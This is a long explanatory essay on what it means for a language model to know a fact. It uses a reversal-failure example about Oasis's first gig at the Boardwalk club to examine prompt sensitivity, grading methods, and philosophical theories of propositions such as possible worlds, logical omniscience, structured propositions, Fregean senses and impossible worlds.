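# When a language model counts as knowing a fact: how propositions are told apart and which prompts count

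## Knowing a fact, and what a model's answers can show

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer, and people who use these programs talk about what a model knows, such as the capital of Germany or the plot of *Emma*. Researchers who test models also talk this way, and publish scores for how much a model knows. But a model may answer one question about a fact correctly and get another question about the same fact wrong, and then it is no longer obvious what "knows" means. Philosophers studied a version of this problem in human believers long before language models existed, and much of their work applies here.

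In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical model to illustrate a failure that real models show. The model correctly answers "the Boardwalk club" when asked, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, in Manchester, on 14 August 1991. But when asked in a fresh conversation, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the model answers "The Stone Roses", who did play there but made their debut elsewhere. Calderon and colleagues call the first question direct and the second reverse because the text from which they took the fact mentions the band before the club.

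The model presumably knows where Oasis played their first gig, since it has just given the right answer. It presumably doesn't know which famous band started out at the Boardwalk. Yet it is hard to say what second fact the model lacks, because both correct answers, written out in full, say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers adjust the weights during training, largely by having the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every user and every question, but the prompt changes. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions or earlier conversation. The model uses its weights to process the prompt,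 and the intermediate numbers in that computation, called activations, are specific to that run.

The model's computation yields a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is why one question can get different answers. Suppose that after "Oasis played their first gig at the" the model gives a 90% probability to a token that leads to "Boardwalk" and most of the rest to one that leads to "Haçienda", another Manchester club. Then about one user in ten gets a wrong answer from the same weights and the same prompt. Operators can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time. Commercial services still return varying answers at that setting, although it should end the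 variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why this happens.

So a single answer is weak evidence, in either direction. Calderon and colleagues deal with this by putting each question to the model many times and having a second model mark the replies. The grade of a question *q* is the share of correct replies among those that the marker could judge:

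*g(q) = c / (c + i)*

where *c* counts the correct replies and *i* the incorrect ones. Give the invented model twenty tries at each question. On the direct question it says "the Boardwalk" nineteen times and "the Haçienda" once, for a grade of 0.95. On the reverse question it says "Oasis" once, names a wrong band eighteen times, and once replies "a Manchester group", which the marker sets aside. That makes 1/19, or about 0.05. The gap between 0.95 and 0.05 is not the luck of the draw.

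A low score might still be the fault of the test, because harmless rewording of a prompt can change a model's accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the research on this and reports some very large effects. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best. A low score on one question is therefore weak evidence of what the weights hold.

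Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think that much of this variation comes from the marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that two common shortcuts produced much of the apparent sensitivity. One is to compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options, without reading any reply, and the other is to accept only an exact wording. If the expected answer were "the Boardwalk club", for example, a model that replied "a venue on Little Peter Street called The Boardwalk" would be marked wrong under the second method. Their result is a good reason to doubt the higher estimates of prompt sensitivity. It does not explain the Oasis case, because even a generous marker would not accept "The Stone Roses" as another way of writing "Oasis".

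A reverse question can have more than one right answer. Other bands, reportedly including Northside, also made their debut at the Boardwalk, so a model that answered "Northside" to "Which band played its first gig there?" would have made no mistake about Oasis. The word "famous" is meant to narrow the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues use web searches to weed out questions that have more than one answer. If the marking is fair, the question is clear and the grades hold up over many tries, then the invented model really can produce the connection between Oasis and the Boardwalk in one direction but not the other.

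### Sentences and propositions

Whether that amounts to knowing the fact depends partly on what a fact is. Philosophers distinguish a sentence from the proposition it expresses. A proposition is what someone says or believes, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences, but they mean the same thing, so in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) they express the same proposition. The encyclopedia's *Propositions* adds that propositions are sharable, meaning that any number of people can believe the same one, whereas a particular utterance is made by one person at one time.

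An inference from the same entry gives a reason to posit propositions. If Thomas has said that cats purr, and Charles believes whatever Thomas says, then Charles believes that cats purr. The simplest explanation is that there is one thing that Thomas said and Charles believes. Tests of models rely on the same idea. An evaluator finds a fact in one sentence, writes a question about it in different words, and takes the reply as evidence of whether the model knows the original fact. That makes sense only if both wordings pick out the same thing that the model might know.

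A fact, as the term is used here, is a true proposition. (Some philosophers object that if snow were not white, the proposition that snow is white would still exist and be false, but the fact would not exist. This objection does not affect the Oasis case.) Calderon and colleagues likewise define a fact as a proposition about two entities, which in the Oasis case are a band and a club. A question states a proposition only when combined with its answer, and on their definition the direct and reverse questions, with their answers, state the same proposition. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but philosophers disagree about choices of this kind.

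The philosopher David Lewis, who did much to develop the theory of possible worlds, suspected that the ordinary notion of a proposition was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". The Oasis case gives his suspicion some support. The order of the names matters for describing what this model can do, but not for stating what is true about Manchester in 1991, so one notion of a proposition may not serve both purposes.

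### Belief, knowledge and the state of the weights

Knowing, believing, hoping and doubting are all attitudes that someone can take to a proposition, and one person may hope what another doubts. The traditional analysis treats knowledge as justified true belief, though philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is enough. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies the form "x knows that p" to language models, where x may be a person or a model and p is a statement. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is a separate matter.

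"Know" here does not imply that a model is conscious. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests "generalized" attitudes for this purpose, which a system can have without having a mind. His simplest case is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs or knowledge in any fuller sense. They may use a more modest word, but the puzzle remains, because the information about Oasis is still available for one question and unavailable for the other.

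Attitudes can also be standing or active (the usual terms are "dispositional" and "occurrent"). Someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous still believes it when they aren't thinking about ties. This standing belief becomes active when they see a plaid tie. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where the weights would hold the standing attitudes and the activations would hold the active ones. When nobody is asking about Oasis, the invented model has no activations that concern the band, so if it knows anything about the band's first gig, that knowledge is a standing feature of its weights. The direct question makes the knowledge active, but the reverse question doesn't, or at least not in a way that leads to the answer.

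A claim about a standing state depends on what would happen under certain conditions, which the claim itself usually leaves unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep, but only if there are conditions under which she would actually run one. Nobody would withdraw the claim because she couldn't do it in deep snow, but most people would hesitate to make it if she had managed it only once, downhill, with a strong wind behind her. People roughly agree on what counts as a fair trial for a runner but agree much less on what counts as one for a language model, so it is less clear what has to be true for an idle model to know something.

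### Two questions in one

The question "Does it know?" combines two questions: which proposition the model is supposed to know, and under which conditions it must be able to use that proposition.

On the coarse-grained view, propositions are the same if they are true in the same possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "The Boardwalk was where Oasis played their first gig" are true in the same possible worlds, so the direct and reverse questions concern one proposition.

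On a fine-grained view, propositions can differ even if they are true in the same possible worlds, for instance because they have the same parts in a different arrangement. "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" might then express different propositions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia raises this as a possible case of distinguishing propositions too finely. If they do differ, the model may know one proposition about Oasis and the Boardwalk without knowing the one that states the same relation in the opposite order.

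Even someone who is sure that there is only one proposition still faces the question about conditions. Similarly, a printed telephone directory contains all its pairs of names and numbers, but they are in alphabetical order by name, so finding a number from a name takes seconds, while finding a name from a number could take days. Whether the book "has" the owner of a given number depends on what the reader wants to use the book for and how long they are willing to look.

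Early tests of whether language models know facts were lenient. As Fierro and colleagues recount, Petroni and colleagues in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model that answers Berlin there may answer Hamburg in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model should have to get every paraphrase right to count as knowing a fact. Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer all their test questions correctly, including the reverse ones. By that rule, the invented model does not know where Oasis played their first gig, even though it gives the right answer nineteen times out of twenty.

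The two replies in the German case, Berlin and Hamburg, contradict each other because Germany has only one capital. Chalmers suggests that where a model's verdict depends on the prompt, it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. That fits the German case well but not the Oasis case, because two bands can make their debuts at the same club. "Oasis started at the Boardwalk" and "The Stone Roses started at the Boardwalk" could both have been true, so the model did not go back on its first answer. It failed to produce that answer when it was wanted and said something false about another band instead.

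The two questions are distinct, but how we answer one affects how much we have to explain in answering the other. Someone who counts a single proposition has to explain the reverse failure as a problem of access, in which the model has the fact but cannot retrieve it when the question starts from the club. Someone who counts two propositions can say that the model knows one and lacks the other, without mentioning access. Both descriptions fit the same weights and the same forty replies, and asking the model the same two questions another thousand times would not decide between them.

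However, distinguishing propositions more finely cannot explain every case in which a model answers correctly at one time and wrongly at another. Suppose the model answers "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" correctly in a fresh conversation but wrongly at the end of a long chat about the Haçienda. Only the conditions differ. The question is worded identically both times, so there is no second sentence that could express a second proposition.

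## Facts as sets of possible worlds, and why knowledge becomes too easy

The coarse-grained view comes with an exact model of knowledge, used by philosophers, linguists and computer scientists. In this model, learning means ruling out possibilities. Someone who doesn't know where Oasis played their first gig has to allow for the Boardwalk, the Haçienda and many other places. Once they find out, they can rule out every possibility in which the gig was somewhere else.

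The philosopher Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, sets out the standard definitions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely the worlds in which it is true. A knower's information state, written *K* here, is the set of worlds that might be the actual one for all the knower knows. The knower knows a proposition *p* if *p* is true in every world in *K*:

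*K ⊆ p*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Belief works the same way, using the set of worlds that fit what someone believes. But *K* must include the actual world, since nobody can know something false, while a belief state can leave it out.

### An example with four worlds

This example uses two questions about 14 August 1991: whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk (O) and whether it rained in Manchester (R). A full possible world settles every question, but four simplified worlds are enough here, one for each combination of answers.

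| World | First gig at the Boardwalk? | Rain? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

Four worlds can form 2⁴ = 16 different sets, counting the empty one, so the example has sixteen propositions. Suppose a model knows where the gig was but has no information about the weather. Its *K* is then {1, 2}, and it knows exactly the propositions that include both of those worlds. There are four:

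- {1, 2}, which is O itself
- {1, 2, 3}, or "O or R"
- {1, 2, 4}, or "O, or it did not rain"
- {1, 2, 3, 4}, the set of all worlds, or "either it rained or it did not"

Four of the other twelve propositions include neither world 1 nor world 2, so the model knows that they are false. "Oasis started somewhere else" is one of them. The remaining eight, including R, are open.

In general, if there are *n* worlds and *K* contains *k* of them, the knower knows 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ propositions, because each world outside *K* may or may not belong to a known proposition. If the model learns that it rained, *K* shrinks to {1} and the number of known propositions doubles to eight. A model with no information on either question has all four worlds in *K* and still knows 2⁰ = 1 proposition, the set of all worlds, so the number can never be zero.

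Defenders of the approach see it as an advantage that a model can be credited with knowing "O or R", even though it has probably never come across that sentence in any text. Speaks (2023), in *Propositions as sets of possible worlds*, gives the example of Bertrand Russell's belief that Big Ben is bigger than Gottlob Frege's earlobe. Russell presumably never thought about it, so a list of the sentences he had considered and accepted would leave it out. But he surely believed it, and the possible-worlds model explains why, because Big Ben is bigger than the earlobe in every world that fitted his beliefs.

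### One necessary truth, which everyone knows

A necessary truth is true in every possible world, so as a proposition it is the set of all worlds, *W*. If *p* and *q* are both necessary truths, then *p* = *W* = *q*, so there is only one necessary proposition. Every knower knows it, because *K* ⊆ *W* whatever *K* contains.

A model also knows whatever follows from what it knows. A proposition *p* entails *q* if *q* is true in every world where *p* is true, that is, if *p* ⊆ *q*. If the model knows *p*, then *K* ⊆ *p*, so *K* ⊆ *q*, and the model knows *q* too. The same holds for several premises together, because if *K* lies inside each of several sets, it also lies inside their overlap. A model that knows that Oasis started at the Boardwalk, and that the Boardwalk was on Little Peter Street, therefore knows that Oasis started on Little Peter Street. This is plausible for a single easy step,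 but the same argument applies when the consequence takes a million steps to derive.

The usual name for these two results is logical omniscience. (*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article on the subject, keeps that name for the result about necessary truths and calls the other one the problem of deduction.)

The second result doesn't depend on the details of *K*. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) shows that it holds for belief if we assume only that propositions are sets of worlds and that anyone who believes "P and Q" believes Q. If P entails Q, then "P" and "P and Q" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition. Anyone who believes P therefore believes "P and Q", and so believes Q. It also follows that nobody believes anything impossible, since an impossible proposition entails every other proposition and anyone who believed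 one would believe everything.

A recent piece of mathematics shows how much knowledge this hands out. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns a function whose behaviour is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the language model made by the company Anthropic. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

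Mathematical truths are usually taken to be necessary. If they are, the Riemann hypothesis is the set *W*. But "2 + 2 = 4" is also true in every world, so it is *W* as well. On this account, the two are the same proposition, and every system that knew anything before November 2026 already knew the Riemann hypothesis. Claude knew it before starting on the proof, and Riemann knew it in 1859. If Chalmers's thermostat knows that the room is at 60 degrees, it knew the hypothesis too. Stanley argues similarly in *"Assertion" and Intentionality* that there is only one mathematical truth, and that we all know it because we all know that 0 = 0.

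Mathematical mistakes are just as hard to describe. If a model always answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, it still knows that 7 × 8 = 56, because that proposition is again *W*. It also doesn't believe that 7 × 8 = 54, because that is true in no world and nobody can believe the impossible. An evaluator who marks the answer wrong therefore has to identify some other proposition that the model is wrong about.

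### From one odd prompt to every wording

The Boardwalk fact is different, because it is contingent: Oasis could have started somewhere else. A model fails to know it if *K* includes world 3 or world 4, and plenty of models could be in that position. Coarse-grained propositions alone don't make this sort of knowledge cheap. It takes an argument with four premises:

1. Propositions are sets of possible worlds.
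2. The sentences that answer the direct and reverse questions are true in the same possible worlds.
3. If a system can access a proposition under some condition, it knows that proposition.
4. Some prompt gives the model access to the proposition that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

Therefore the model knows this proposition, whichever of the sentences expresses it.

Premise 2 depends on how we read "The famous band that started at the Boardwalk was Oasis." If the sentence implies that no other famous band started there, it is false in some worlds where the direct sentence is true. Without that implication, the two sentences are true in the same worlds.

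In the Oasis case, the direct question is enough to make premise 4 true, because the invented model answers it correctly nineteen times out of twenty. But premise 3 doesn't require the successful prompt to be sensible. Suppose another model gets the direct question wrong, along with the reverse question and every natural paraphrase of either. It answers correctly only when the question is in pig Latin and comes after a recipe for leek soup. By premise 3, this model knows where Oasis played their first gig. By premises 1 and 2, it also knows this under the plain English wording, even though it gets that question wrong every time. With millions of prompts to try, an evaluator could probably find a working prompt for each of a great many facts. If prompts that contain the answer are allowed, the model would count as knowing almost every fact.

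The conclusion is about what the model knows, and it does not predict that the model will start answering the reverse question correctly. That makes the conclusion hard to refute by experiment and the word "knows" much less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

This result comes from premise 3. If we keep premises 1 and 2 but replace premise 3 with Calderon and colleagues' stricter rule, the invented model fails because of the reverse question. Since there is only one proposition, the model then doesn't know it under the direct wording either. So the coarse-grained view requires the same answer for both wordings, but that answer can be yes or no. The model's forty replies don't perfectly fit either *K* = {1, 2} or *K* = {1, 2, 3, 4}, so somebody has to decide between them. Under premise 3, we choose the smaller set, which credits the model with more knowledge.

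A model counts as knowing necessary truths whichever candidate for *K* we choose, because *W* includes every world in either one. A stricter rule about which prompts count can therefore stop a model from counting too easily as knowing facts about Manchester, but it can't do so for facts about prime numbers.

Dropping *K* and judging mathematical knowledge by answers alone doesn't help either. Soysal points out that if there is only one necessary proposition, whoever knows it knows every mathematical truth, whatever model of knowledge we adopt. A lenient rule would therefore credit a language model with knowing all of mathematics for getting one sum right, while a strict rule would imply that a language model that gets one sum wrong doesn't know that 2 + 2 = 4.

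### Why anyone would accept this

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of coarse-grained propositions, knew of these results. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) argues for a "pragmatic" approach to the mind over a "linguistic" one, which means starting from what beliefs do for people rather than from the sentences people use to express them. A later essay, "Assertion Revisited", describes representing something as distinguishing between possibilities, which is all that a set of worlds does.

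One of his reasons concerns action. In his view, to believe something is to be inclined to act in ways that would probably satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose a fan wants to photograph the place where Oasis started and believes that it was the Boardwalk. The fan will go to Little Peter Street whether their memory stores the fact with the band first or the club first. The possibilities the fan has ruled out explain the trip. Stalnaker concluded that two agents can have the same beliefs even if they represent them in radically different forms.

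Stalnaker's other reason comes from the way beliefs carry information. The number of rings in a tree indicates its age because, under the right conditions, a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old. Stalnaker thought belief worked similarly, so that to believe *p* is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one would be in only if *p* were true. Bjerring and Tang (2023) show in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that logical omniscience follows directly. If *p* entails *q*, a state that occurs only if *p* is true also occurs only if *q* is true, so anyone who believes *p* also believes *q*. Every state occurs only if 2 + 2 = 4, so anyone who believes anything also believes that 2 + 2 = 4.

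This approach suits minds that don't contain sentences. Speaks borrows the example of Fido, a dog who digs in the garden because he saw his master bury a bone there. It would be strange to ask which sentence Fido believes. The approach is similarly appealing for language models, since we could say what a model knows without first working out what form a fact takes in its weights.

However, the argument from action is less convincing for a language model than for the fan. The fan makes the same trip either way, but a language model mostly answers questions, and in the Oasis case its answers depend on which name comes first. If beliefs are whatever explains behaviour, they need to explain this difference too.

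The argument from indication also has a gap. Stanley suspects that it takes coarse-grained facts for granted, because a state that indicates *p* indicates "the same fact" as one that indicates an equivalent *q* only if facts are coarse-grained to begin with. And according to Soysal, Stalnaker conceded in 2010 that his account of belief does not entail that propositions are sets of worlds. So the reasons for the coarse-grained view are weaker than they looked in 1984. Soysal also argues that if we do assume that propositions are sets of worlds, the account still entails that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs.

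Stalnaker had an argument that his account was right about when propositions are identical, but he also had examples that seemed to show it was wrong, and he admitted that "the proper response is not so clear". In "The Problem of Logical Omniscience" (1991), he pointed out that computing anything would make no sense for an agent that already knew every consequence of what it knew. On Soysal's reading of that paper, knowledge requires both having information and being able to make one's actions depend on it.

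### Ignorance about what sentences mean

Stalnaker's main answer for mathematics was to find something else for people to be ignorant of. When someone seems not to know a necessary truth, he argued, they are really ignorant of which proposition a sentence expresses. Soysal gives the example of Ola, who doesn't seem to know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's account Ola does know the necessary proposition, like everybody else, but not that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses it. That is a contingent fact, since the numeral or the word "prime" could have meant something else. In symbols, what Ola is missing is

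*{w : "5,801 is prime" expresses W in w}*

This set leaves out some worlds, so *K* need not lie inside it. Different sentences also give different sets, because any one sentence could have meant something else while the others kept their meanings. So there are as many things to learn in mathematics as there are mathematical sentences, even though propositions are still sets of worlds. On this view, Alpöge and Claude established in November 2026 that the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis expresses a truth, and the model that answers 54 is wrong about the sentence "7 × 8 = 54".

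This diagnosis is clearly right in some cases. In the blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." He is quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, people who don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may just not know the word.

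But Schwarz also gives cases that ignorance of words explains poorly. He showed his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is divisible by 3. He writes that she could not have said of any step in the explanation that she hadn't known it. He also describes a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows where all the pieces are and how they move, and would learn nothing new from any single step of an explanation, but has trouble putting the steps together.

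The Oasis case is more like the chess game. If the model is shown both sentences side by side and correctly replies that they mean the same thing, it is hard to see which word it has failed to understand. This is a problem for saying that the model knows the Boardwalk proposition but doesn't realise that the reverse sentence expresses it.

Speaks has a more general objection. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two other whole numbers raised to the same power. Many people understand that sentence without knowing whether it is true. But if they know that the sentence means that there is no such sum, what they know entails that the sentence is true, because the theorem holds in every world. By closure, they know that it is true. Defenders can consistently reply that such people don't, strictly speaking, know the proposition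 about what the sentence means. But that is awkward to say about experts, who know what such a sentence means if anyone does. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already part of Mathlib, and according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.

### The trouble with consequences

Stalnaker raised another problem, which several other philosophers had also noticed. Suppose someone knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that its rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. These are facts about sentences, so they are contingent and people can learn them. But together they entail that every theorem of the system expresses a truth. By closure, this person knows of every theorem, however obscure, that it is true.

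Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On this account, anyone who knew that these axioms were true and that Lean's rules were sound therefore knew that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was true, even before anyone had written the proof. It also implies that the dozens of people who spent a day compiling 17 million lines of code to confirm the result already knew it.

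Stalnaker's solution was that a person may have more than one belief state at once, each guiding behaviour in a different kind of situation. Philosophers call these states fragments. David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so a single set of worlds can't represent them, but two or more sets can. Each fragment is still a set of worlds, so it still includes every consequence of the beliefs in it. But a person who knows the axioms in one fragment and the rules in another need not know the theorems in either.

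Bjerring and Tang accept both parts of this answer for the sake of argument, the ignorance about sentences and the fragments, but object that it still implies that people know far too much. Suppose that, within a single fragment, a person knows that certain premises express truths, understands them, and knows the few rules needed to derive some conclusion. In every world in the fragment, the premises express truths and the rules hold, so the first line derived from them also expresses a truth. That line can then serve as a premise for the second, and so on to the conclusion. The person therefore knows the conclusion in that same fragment, however long the derivation is. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to give a person knowledge of extremely complicated sentences.

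Someone could avoid the result by supposing that minds are much more fragmented, so that nobody ever has two premises and a rule in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that we could then no longer expect people to draw even the most obvious conclusions. For example, we could not expect someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, to accept that Rome has many fountains.

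Another reply is that people can know a general rule without recognising every instance of it. This does happen, but usually because the person hasn't grasped the form of a complicated formula. In the case Bjerring and Tang describe, the person understands the sentences involved. It also doesn't help to say that ordinary people never know rules in their general form. First-year logic students learn them, and it seems implausible that this makes the students omniscient.

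The objection seems right to me as a criticism of fragments, at least for someone concentrating on one problem. Soysal makes a similar point about her character Ola, who can have all the axioms and rules in mind for the single task of proving a theorem and still not know whether it is true.

Soysal wants to keep propositions as sets of worlds, along with Stalnaker's idea that mathematical ignorance is about sentences, but she gives up the rule that a person knows *p* whenever *K* ⊆ *p*. In her model, mathematical knowledge also requires the computational ability to access the information about sentences, so Ola can know the axioms without knowing all the theorems. Schwarz also thinks the hard cases are problems of access, and that fragments are too crude to describe them. For example, a chess player can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight.

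Stalnaker described a simple machine that shows the same gap without any sentences, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses it at length. The machine takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states settle whether the sum is odd or even, so any set of worlds that represents what the two components register already includes the answer. But the machine can't act on that answer until someone adds a third component that compares the other two, even though the new component brings in no new information about the numbers.

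## Finer ways of telling facts apart, and how fine is too fine

Stalnaker and Soysal still treat propositions as sets of possible worlds and look for another source of the problem. Many other philosophers think this treatment causes it. It makes "2 + 2 = 4" and the Riemann hypothesis, if true, the same proposition, although they are about different things. If propositions had more detail, someone could know the sum without knowing the hypothesis. Perhaps a model could also know where Oasis started without knowing which famous band started at the Boardwalk.

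Philosophers have added the detail in several ways. Most of them deal with the Riemann hypothesis quite easily, but the Oasis case is harder.

### Propositions with parts

The best-known proposal is that a proposition has parts in a certain arrangement, much as a sentence does. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) describes most fully, the parts are the things the words stand for. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition that consists of Jason, Patty and the relation of loving. Scott Soames and Nathan Salmon, who developed this version in the 1980s, write propositions as ordered lists. In their notation, the Oasis proposition would be

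*⟨⟨Oasis, the Boardwalk⟩, D⟩*

where *D* is the relation between a band and the place where it played its first gig. The proposition is true in a possible world if *D* holds there between Oasis and the Boardwalk, in that order. The order matters because "Patty loves Jason" has the same three parts as "Jason loves Patty" and may still be false when the other is true.

The Riemann hypothesis and "2 + 2 = 4" are now different propositions, because only the first has Riemann's function as a part. They are still true in the same worlds, but it no longer follows that anyone who knows one knows the other. Riemann could know that 2 + 2 = 4 when he put the hypothesis forward in 1859 without knowing that the hypothesis was true. A model that answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8 can be wrong about 7 × 8 itself, so we don't need to look for a sentence whose meaning it has misunderstood.

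### Senses and guises

Structured propositions of this kind are still too coarse for some purposes. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and "Samuel Clemens is Samuel Clemens" express propositions with the same parts in the same arrangement. Soames and Salmon accept that these sentences express one proposition, although only the first seems informative.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892. The standard example is the planet Venus, which people called Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning. As *Proper Names and Descriptions* explains, someone who fully understands both sentences may sincerely agree that Hesperus appears in the evening sky and sincerely deny that Phosphorus does. Frege's solution was that a name has both a reference, which here is the planet, and a sense, which is the way the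 name presents it. He built propositions out of senses, so the two sentences about Venus express different propositions. The Riemann hypothesis and "2 + 2 = 4" also have different senses, so they too are different propositions.

Senses are of limited help in the Oasis example. The reverse question calls the venue "the Boardwalk", the same name the model gives in reply to the direct question. If the reverse question had instead called it "the club on Little Peter Street", a Fregean could say that the model knows the club under one sense and not under the other. As it is, a Fregean who wants two propositions has to find the difference in the rest of the sentence.

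The usual argument for Frege's view also doesn't quite fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets it out with two principles that connect belief to sentences:

- If someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, they believe what it expresses.
- If they deny it or withhold acceptance in the same way, they don't believe what it expresses.

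Lois Lane accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong". By these principles, she believes what the first sentence expresses and doesn't believe what the second expresses, so they must express different things. The same argument doesn't work for the invented model, which gets one question right and the other wrong, because the principles are about whole sentences that someone has considered. A reverse question supplies only part of a sentence, and a model that fills in the rest wrongly hasn't denied the correct version, because nobody has shown it that version.

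Salmon instead distinguishes the ways Lois can believe a single proposition. He treats belief as a relation between a person, a proposition and a guise, which is a way the proposition is presented to that person. Someone believes a proposition if they believe it under at least one guise. So Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, because she believes it under the "Superman" guise, but she wouldn't recognise her belief in the words "Clark Kent is strong". Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

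On this account, the Oasis example involves one proposition, which the model grasps under a guise that starts from the band but not under one that starts from the club. One guise is enough, so the model knows the proposition. Guises here play much the same role as kinds of question. They can also be combined with sets of worlds, but then everyone has always known the Riemann hypothesis under the guise of "2 + 2 = 4", and Alpöge and Claude's achievement in November 2026 was to know it under a better guise.

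### Worlds that could not exist

One can also keep propositions as sets of worlds and allow more worlds. The philosopher Hintikka had defended the possible-worlds analysis of knowledge since 1962, and critics objected that it committed him to logical omniscience. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), he replied by allowing worlds that are logically impossible but that a person might not be able to rule out.

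Bjerring and Schwarz's *Granularity problems* illustrates this with a simple version. A world is any set of English sentences, and a sentence is true at a world if it belongs to the set. Some of these worlds contain "2 + 2 = 4" but not the Riemann hypothesis, so the two sentences express different propositions. Mathematicians could not rule out every world where the hypothesis was false until it was proved in November 2026. This version keeps the attractive idea that learning means ruling out possibilities.

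However, impossible worlds break the usual rule for "and". In ordinary possible-worlds semantics, "A and B" is true at a world if A and B are both true there. This rule fails for impossible worlds because some of them contain A and B without containing "A and B". The simple version, which treats each world as a set of sentences, instead counts "A and B" as true at a world if the set contains that sentence. Bjerring and Schwarz point out that this new rule would be just as correct if "and" meant "or".

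They also use an argument that Bjerring published in 2013 about contradictions in elementary logic, which can be adapted to the Riemann hypothesis. The argument assumes that worlds are complete: for every sentence, each world contains either it or its negation. Suppose a world contains the negation of the hypothesis. In a fully written-out proof of the hypothesis, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. If the world contains the negation of any line, then at the first such line it contains either the negation of an axiom, or the premises of a simple step along with the negation of its conclusion. If the world contains no such negation, it contains the whole proof, and therefore both the hypothesis and its negation. In each case, the world is blatantly inconsistent. A competent mathematician in 2025 could have dismissed any world like that, and so should have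 had no worlds left in which the hypothesis was false. But competent mathematicians didn't know whether the hypothesis was true.

A defender can allow incomplete worlds, which contain neither a given line nor its negation. Bjerring and Schwarz reply that this doesn't help with a mathematician who is certain that every line is either true or false. For the mathematician, a world with gaps isn't a complete way things might be.

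Some sets of sentences contain "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" but leave out "The Boardwalk was where Oasis played their first gig". If we admit those sets as worlds, the two sentences express different propositions; otherwise they may express the same one. The theory doesn't determine whether to admit them. In *Hyperintensional Propositions*, Jago argues that a satisfactory account of this kind relies on things much like the ordered lists above, so heavily that either notion of a proposition can be defined in terms of the other. If that is right, adding worlds won't settle the Oasis case unless we already know how the lists should look.

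### What makes a sentence true

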